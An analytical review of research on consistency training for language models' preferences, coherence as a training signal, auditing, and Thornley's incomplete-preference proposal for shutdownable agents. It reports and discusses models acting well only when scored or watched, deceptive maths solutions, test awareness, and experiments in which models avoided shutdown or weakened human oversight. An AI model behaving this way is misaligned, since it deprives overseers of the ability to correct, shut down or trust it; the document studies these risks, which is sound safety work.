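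### Several rankings behind one set of answers

Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that some models switch between several rankings. Training could make such a model look consistent by getting it to use one ranking almost every time developers score it, without changing any of the rankings.

Suppose a model has the three rankings from Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and picks one of them at random for each comparison, with the probabilities in the table. We can then work out how often its three choices form a cycle.

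| Probability of A-B-C | Probability of B-C-A | Probability of C-A-B | Choices that form a cycle |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

In the last row, a developer would see a model that almost never has cyclic preferences. But the other two rankings still exist, and a different role or kind of task could bring them back. This would matter little if the model only ever answered questionnaires, but a lot if developers tested it as an adviser and then used it as an agent that applies for jobs.

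Sometimes developers want a model to keep several rankings, one for each group of users. *Position* proposes two rules for this case. Users with the same declared principles should get answers that agree in substance and respect those principles. Where two groups' principles conflict, an answer for one group shouldn't satisfy the principles of the other. With these rules, a model can't get a perfect score by giving everyone an average of all the groups' values. The rules assume that someone knows which rankings the model should have, so they don't help with rankings that nobody has noticed.

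A capable model might also recognise when it is being scored, and answer consistently for that reason while pursuing something else when it isn't.

### Is coherence a sign of truth?

The case for optimising coherence is stronger than these failures suggest. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why models can improve without being given correct answers. They argue that debate between copies of a model, training on a model's own outputs, and some related methods all approximately maximise the same quantity.

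This quantity is the coherence of a whole set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, which depends on how well the earlier answers predict each later one:

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give all the answers together. In the paper's example, people choose sauces for burgers and chips. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips, by 35% to 30% in both cases. But everyone who has mayonnaise on one has it on the other, so mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips has a probability of 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is therefore more coherent ($\log_2 0.3 \approx -1.7$ against $\log_2 0.175 \approx -2.5$), although it is not the most popular sauce for either food.

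Without its minus sign, coherence is also the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model as a code, so coherent answers have short descriptions. This connects it to regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated solutions so that a model learns general patterns instead of memorising examples. Suppose a set of answers has a description of $L$ bits, and we check it against $N$ correct answers. Leaving out a term for how certain we want to be, its accuracy on the checked questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most about

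$$\sqrt{L/N}$$

With 10,000 checked answers, the limit is 0.2 for a description of 400 bits and 0.1 for one of 100 bits. If the description is longer than 10,000 bits, the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that among penalties based on description length, the best one uses the closest available approximation to the process that generated the data, and they suggest using a pretrained language model for this. The proof compares penalties by the accuracy they guarantee in very unlucky cases. If a typical set of answers takes 100 bits to describe, these cases must have a probability far below 1 in $2^{100}$. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Their theory also assumes that the order of the training examples doesn't matter, which is only approximately true.

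#### What the theory means for preferences

The theory supports adding coherence to training that also uses correct answers. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that training for coherence alone can do nearly as well when the model has already learned from enough correct answers. Even then, the result would depend heavily on what the model learned from those answers. Preferences about jobs have no correct answers in this sense, so the theorem doesn't show that more coherent preferences are better ones.

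Coherence in this sense also differs from the absence of conflict. Preferring mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips isn't contradictory, and it scores lower only because it is less common. Conversely, if the lawyer's preference cycle is common among the people whose writing a model learned from, it could be the most predictable set of preferences, and so the most coherent. Maximising $\chi$ would make a model more typical of its training data, including the typical inconsistencies.

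#### Evidence for the theory

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter model answer 100 primary-school maths problems repeatedly, each time using its answers to some of them as examples for the others. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 25% to 36%. The best round in each run averaged 46%, but that figure partly reflects luck because the best of the 40 rounds was picked afterwards. In early trials, some runs collapsed into narrow, repetitive answers. The researchers reduced this by basing half of each new answer's probability on the original prompt instead of the latest answers.

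Another experiment suggests that coherence can expose deception. Researchers had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related maths problems. When a much smaller model judged the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones a higher probability. But the honest solutions made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did.

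Qiu and colleagues conclude that only a true answer can be plausible in many related contexts. This goes too far, since a good novel can be coherent for hundreds of pages without being true. Also, the prompt that produced the deceptive solutions didn't ask GPT-5 to make them support one another. A model trained to make its deceptions support one another might do better.

The researchers also checked how closely coherence tracked eight models' scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They measured coherence using Qwen models of different sizes. As the Qwen models grew, the trend in how well coherence matched the scores was most favourable for those that had only been through the first phase of training, and least favourable for those trained on human preferences. Eight models are few, and LMArena scores measure popularity as much as truth. But the result is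 a reason not to assume that coherence is as good a guide after a model has learned to please people.

### Telling the difference

*Position* responds to the worry about pretence by arguing that deceptive strategies become harder to sustain when the tests cover a rich enough range of situations. This is a good reply if the inconsistency survives only where nobody tests for it, because tests that include more roles, formats and tasks leave fewer situations in which a second ranking could reappear.

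But a wide range of consistency tests won't expose a model that ranks jobs alphabetically or has entrenched an arbitrary leaning, because such a model is consistent everywhere. To detect the problem, developers have to look at what the model prefers and whether it responds to anything that matters.

#### New contexts

One check is to leave some roles and formats out of training and then test the model on them. If cycles fell from 15% to 1% in questionnaires but only from 15% to 14% in letters of advice, the training would have taught the model little more than how to answer questionnaires. *Position* expresses the hope that consistency will spread more widely, comparing it to instruction following, which models learn from a limited set of examples and then apply to new cases.

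Researchers should spread a single set of comparisons across contexts, because counting cycles within each new context can miss conflicts between contexts. A model could rank the big firm first and the government office last in questionnaires, and do the opposite when it writes advice, without a cycle in either ranking. Researchers might instead ask about the big firm and the small firm in a questionnaire, request advice about the small firm and the government office, and have the model act as an agent that must accept an offer from either the government office or the big firm. A preference that the model has only in questionnaires is then likely to cause a contradiction somewhere.

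#### Graded variations

Ajayi and colleagues' ladders are useful here because a memorised answer doesn't cover cases where an option gets slightly better. The model that ranks jobs alphabetically would recommend the big firm however bad its hours became. A ladder alone can't detect this, since a flat curve passes the monotonicity test. Researchers also need to check that a large enough improvement eventually changes the choice.

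They could then compare the points at which it changes. Suppose a model answering a questionnaire chooses the big firm once it pays £8,000 more than the small one. If the model recommends the big firm to the same person only once the gap reaches £20,000, it gives free evenings more weight when it writes advice, even though its answers in the two contexts might match when pay isn't mentioned. These numbers are less likely to match by accident than yes-or-no answers are.

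#### Stated values and conduct

*Position* cites research in which models claimed traits such as honesty in questionnaires but didn't reliably display them in other tasks. Developers can look for the same gap in preferences. They can ask a model how it weighs career against family, and later give it a task in which the two compete but nobody mentions values, such as arranging a week's meetings for someone whose diary includes a school play.

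The comparison has to use behaviour that the developers didn't train. Zhou and colleagues trained for agreement between the two rankings they compared, so the agreement afterwards is evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence about anything else the model does.

#### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's activations to find out what produces its answers. Before they trained anything, Irpan and colleagues recorded a small Gemma model's activations as it read a question, then copied them over its activations as it read the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the change. Copying the activations at only one layer gave 65%, so the suggestion affected the model's answers through many layers.

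Researchers could test preferences in a similar way, by looking for activations that represent how good a job is, changing them, and checking whether the model's choices shift by a similar amount when it answers a questionnaire, writes a letter of advice and acts as an agent. If only the questionnaire answers changed, the activations would represent something specific to questionnaires rather than a general preference. If all three changed together, that would be better evidence of a single aim than any number of consistent answers.

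If developers train on activations, similar activations stop being an independent check and guarantee no more than similar answers do. After Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained to make its activations for the two prompts match, more than half of the jailbreaks in one test still succeeded. A fast rise in reward can also be a warning sign. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight problems, a Llama model nearly reached its highest reward after 55 steps and gained 11 points on a test of other problems, while a Qwen model took 302 steps and gained 30. The models whose reward rose fastest often wrote reasoning that didn't support their final answers. A consistency score that becomes nearly perfect within a few dozen steps deserves similar suspicion.

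## Would more consistent models be safer?

Suppose a penalty made a model's aims more consistent, and not only its answers. The model would then weigh things the same way whether it was filling in a questionnaire, writing a letter of advice or acting for a user. This might make it easier to trust and check, but it might also make a harmful model more effective.

### Trust and prediction

Ajayi and colleagues argue that before we can trust an agent, human or AI, we have to be confident that its values are coherent and that they are reasonable, in the sense that a pluralistic society could accept them. If a model gives the lawyer sensible advice about three job offers, but she can't predict from this how it would advise her on a fourth, she can't rely on it for the fourth. Ajayi and colleagues think coherence is probably necessary to trust agents in situations unlike those in their training.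 They suggest using their coherence scores as a reward in future training.

However, an agent can be predictable without being coherent. The lawyer's preferences among the three job offers form a cycle, but her husband can predict which she would choose from any two, because her preferences are stable and he knows them. A stranger with a coherent ranking is harder to predict if she has never told anyone what it is.

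Coherence does make dispositions easier to learn. A list of 100 jobs contains 4,950 pairs. If someone's choices between the jobs follow no overall pattern, we have to observe their choice for every pair, but if they follow a single ranking, fewer than 600 well-chosen comparisons are enough to predict the rest. This is an advantage because nobody can test a model on every choice it will face. But a model can offer much of this advantage without being fully coherent. In Ajayi and colleagues' ladder experiment, a simple formula predicted unseen choices well, although many of the models' curves failed the monotonicity test.

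Predictions also depend on how the overseer describes the options. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace argues, much as Isaacs does, that any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose a model turns down bribes when it thinks someone is watching and takes them when it doesn't. Its preferences are coherent if we distinguish watched bribes from unwatched ones. An overseer who doesn't distinguish them may see the model turn down fifty bribes and wrongly predict that it will always refuse. A penalty for inconsistency would help only if it compared the model's behaviour in the two situations, which is hard to arrange if the model can tell when someone is scoring it.

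### Auditing

*Position* claims that consistent models would be easier to audit. One reason to believe this is that auditors find steady faults more easily than occasional ones. If a model mishandles a certain request 1% of the time, auditors have a 37% chance of missing the fault in 100 trials ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), whereas one trial is enough to find a fault that occurs every time.

*Position* emphasises self-description. If developers trained a model until its statements about itself matched its behaviour, auditors could ask it about that behaviour instead of searching for hidden deception. A deceptive model might report that it meant to deceive them. The paper cites a model that reported its own misalignment, and suggests that a model that explained itself consistently would be worth having in high-stakes work even if it were somewhat less accurate.

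But a model whose explanations match its behaviour isn't necessarily honest, as *Position* concedes. If people judge the explanations, they may reward the most plausible ones, and the model may learn to give plausible explanations whether or not they are true. An auditor would need to check whether the explanations predict what the model does in new cases, especially where an honest answer would reflect badly on the model.

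### Harmful aims and goal-directedness

An agent's values can be coherent but unreasonable. Andrews concedes that coherence doesn't restrict which aims an agent has. An agent that always chooses the more dangerous of two products has a complete and transitive ranking, so a training penalty for cyclic preferences would never apply to it.

Penalising inconsistency could also strengthen a harmful aim that was weak to begin with. Suppose a model writes 100 letters to a council about whether to close a homeless shelter, 60 in favour of closure and 40 against. Most of the letters cancel out, leaving a net 20 in favour. If training made the model consistent by amplifying its more frequent answer, all 100 letters would favour closure, five times the original net support. If only 40 of the original letters had favoured closure, the same training would have made the model oppose it every time.

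AI Impacts makes a similar point about agents in general. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different priorities will waste much of its effort, because each undoes the others' policies. Coherent agents waste less, so they tend to be more goal-directed, meaning roughly that they behave similarly across situations and gather resources to achieve their goals.

Coherence doesn't logically require goals. An agent that only twitches on the ground is coherent if its utility function ranks that exact series of twitches highest. But AI Impacts thinks agents rarely become coherent in this way, because a small adjustment to their preferences is usually enough to make them consistent. Suppose an agent is unsure whether to buy a red ball for 10 to 15 blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a value of 12 than to develop an unrelated desire to ride a dolphin. It would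 then pursue much the same aims as before, but more efficiently.

The strength of the pressure towards coherence is unclear. An agent will remove its own incoherence only if it can detect it, would lose enough from it to bother, treats that loss as a reason to change, and can change its preferences. AI Impacts accepts that the pressure may often be too weak to matter, and that it doesn't apply to systems that have no preferences their choices could frustrate.

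A consistency penalty removes several of these obstacles, because the developers detect the inconsistency and the training changes the model. Doubts about whether agents would become coherent by themselves are therefore less reassuring when developers are training them to be coherent. But a model doesn't acquire a reason to gather resources just because its answers about jokes or city populations become more consistent. The penalty matters more in an agent that already carries out long projects.

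### A stable self-model

*Position* raises another objection to its own proposal, which is that penalising inconsistency could encourage a model to form a self-model, meaning a single representation of what it is, what it tends to do and how people treat it. A model doesn't strictly need one to behave and describe itself consistently, because it could learn thousands of separate pairings of behaviour and description for different contexts. But a self-model would be simpler, and its advantage would grow with the number of contexts the penalty covers.

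A self-model could help a model work out its own situation. Language models learn from training text that developers test AI systems before releasing them. A model with a self-model might also recognise that it is one of those systems and that the current conversation is a test. If its policy was to appear well-behaved when observed and act differently at other times, it could then follow that policy more effectively.

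*Position* doesn't regard this objection as decisive, because agency isn't harmful in itself and developers should keep testing for deception and for awareness of being tested. This is sensible, but these tests are least reliable on the kind of model the objection describes, since such a model may recognise that it is being tested. But the objection is still speculative, and the paper reports no experiment on whether consistency training produces a self-model.

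### Do capable models fail consistently?

These dangers matter most if models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong aim. They could instead fail by doing something different each time, with no aim behind it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure which kind of failure is more common. They divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

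Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose three assistants should each book a meeting for 3 pm, and we measure their errors in hours.

| When the assistant books the meeting | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
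| Always 6 pm | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Half the time 3 pm, half the time 9 pm | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Half the time noon, half the time 6 pm | 0 | 9 | 100% |

Error-incoherence is different from incoherence in a set of preferences. A model that gave the same three cyclic answers every time would have incoherent preferences but no variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

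The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right destination sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

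Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. A model that guesses differently each time at a physics question may still have the same aims throughout. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They warn that if developers reward the wrong things, consistent errors could dominate as models become more capable. The models they tested date from 2025, and today's are considerably stronger.

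Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error without causing more accidents. If bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance falls from 10 to 4, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although the model has improved in both respects.

Reducing variance doesn't reduce bias, which weakens the case for a consistency penalty even if erratic failures are the main problem. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If the assistant in the table's second row averaged 32 of its bookings, it would nearly always choose a time close to 6 pm. It would be more consistent, but it would almost never book the meeting for 3 pm, which it does half the time without averaging.

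### Leaving some preferences incomplete

A consistent agent with a harmful aim would be less dangerous if people could always shut it down. But an agent can usually achieve more of what it wants by continuing to run, so it may resist being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes to prevent this by training agents to have incomplete preferences.

He uses "trajectory" to mean, roughly, the whole life of an agent up to its shutdown. The agent should have preferences among trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, an investment agent would prefer a five-day life in which it earned its user £100 to one in which it earned £50. It would have no preference between either of these and a ten-day life, however much it earned in the ten days.

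Ranking the different lengths as equal wouldn't work. Suppose the agent values five days earning £100 exactly as much as ten days earning £200. If it finds a way to earn £201 in ten days, it will prefer the longer life and may resist shutdown. If it can earn only £199, it will prefer the shorter life and may try to get itself shut down. A gap in its preferences survives such changes, just as the lawyer can stay undecided despite an extra thousand a year. A large enough difference in pay would settle her choice, but Thornley wants gaps that no improvement can close.

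In the real world an agent usually chooses between gambles, because it can't be sure when someone will shut it down. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, his agent would prefer gamble $X$ to gamble $Y$ whenever

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l) > \sum_{l} u(Y \mid l)$$

Here $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the agent's life has length $l$, and both gambles must allow the same lengths. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula. The table shows how this affects an agent that could give up 1 to make shutdown after five days much less likely.

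| Option | Utility if it runs 5 days | Utility if it runs 10 days | Chance of 10 days | Expected utility | Thornley's sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave shutdown alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 | 14 |
| Pay 1 to resist | 3 | 9 | 99% | 8.94 | 12 |

An agent that maximises expected utility accepts a loss to resist. Thornley's agent doesn't, because resisting loses it 1 whichever length it gets, and it gives no weight to the improved odds. Without that loss, the two sums would be equal and the formula wouldn't settle the choice.

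The agent's other aims can be arbitrarily bad. Thornley's example is an agent whose only other aim is to make paperclips, and he presents the proposal as a last line of defence for when developers have failed to give an agent good aims. He expects the preferences it calls for to be easier to train than a dislike of resisting shutdown. Developers can easily observe how long an agent runs, whereas what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For instance, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying her doesn't.

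He also argues that money pumps wouldn't force the agent to complete its preferences, because developers could train it to make plans and stick to them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps shutdown separate from an agent's other aims in a similar way. It treats each option as a pair of an ordinary act and a decision about whether to shut down, and requires preferences about each part to be independent of preferences about the other.

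#### Experiments with incomplete preferences

The training method, which Thornley set out in 2024 in *The Shutdown Problem*, treats an agent as lacking a preference when it chooses at random. The agent attempts the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and earns less for choosing a length it has already chosen often. In the experiments, agents collect coins on a small grid, where they can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward on attempt $i$ is

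$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

where $c$ is the value of the coins it collects, $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of that length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $a$ is how often it has already chosen this one, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long life on its first attempt. On the second attempt, the multiplier is about 0.95 if it chooses the long life again and 1.05 if it switches. Since it can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

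In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this on very simple agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks and tested them on grids that were not used in training. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written multiple-choice versions of the task. Usefulness is the share of available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each of two lengths with equal probability, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

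| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grid agent (PPO algorithm) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent (A2C algorithm) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

All three agents scored 0 for neutrality with the ordinary reward. On the grids used for training, the ordinary reward produced more useful agents, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random helped the other agents by keeping them from memorising those grids. The Llama result is weaker evidence that the training carries over to new situations, because the test questions differed from the training questions only in the coin values and the order of the options.

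They also gave Llama 100 questions in which it could weaken human oversight by influencing an overseer. The version with the ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, and the version with the new reward 47%. That is a large improvement, but choosing at random would do about as well. The option that preserved oversight also had a higher payoff for any given length of life, so an agent that followed Thornley's formula would always choose it, as long as both options left the same lengths possible. Cullen and colleagues leave direct tests of the formula, and of more complex agents, to future work.

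#### The cost in performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents do badly when it would be better to keep going. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or $N$ coins in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long life and gets $N$, while a neutral agent chooses each life half the time and gets $(1+N)/2$ on average. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as $N$ grows, although with two possible lengths it is always less than half of what the ordinary agent gets. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that live equally long.

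Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that she shouldn't pay her taxes because she will be better off having kept the money whether or not she goes to jail. She forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that his agents could still be useful in the wider world, where lengths are uncertain. The agents would act like someone who is certain that she can't change the date of her death but still works towards her goals. This answers part of the objection, since such an agent wouldn't keep choosing at random between short and long projects. But by the same formula, it wouldn't pay 1 for a backup battery that would save a ten-day project from a power cut, so its users would have to arrange the backup themselves.

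Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which models learned partway through a series of maths problems that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. But nothing important was at stake, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are weak evidence of how a more capable agent with a harmful aim would behave.

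Thornley's proposal also conflicts with the simplest consistency penalties. If we twice offer his agent the same choice between shutting down early and shutting down late, its answers should match only about half the time. A penalty for mismatched answers would remove that randomness and give the agent a preference about when to shut down. To use both methods, developers would have to exempt choices between shutdown times from the penalty. This could be difficult, because many ordinary choices, such as whether to take on another task, also affect how long an agent keeps running.
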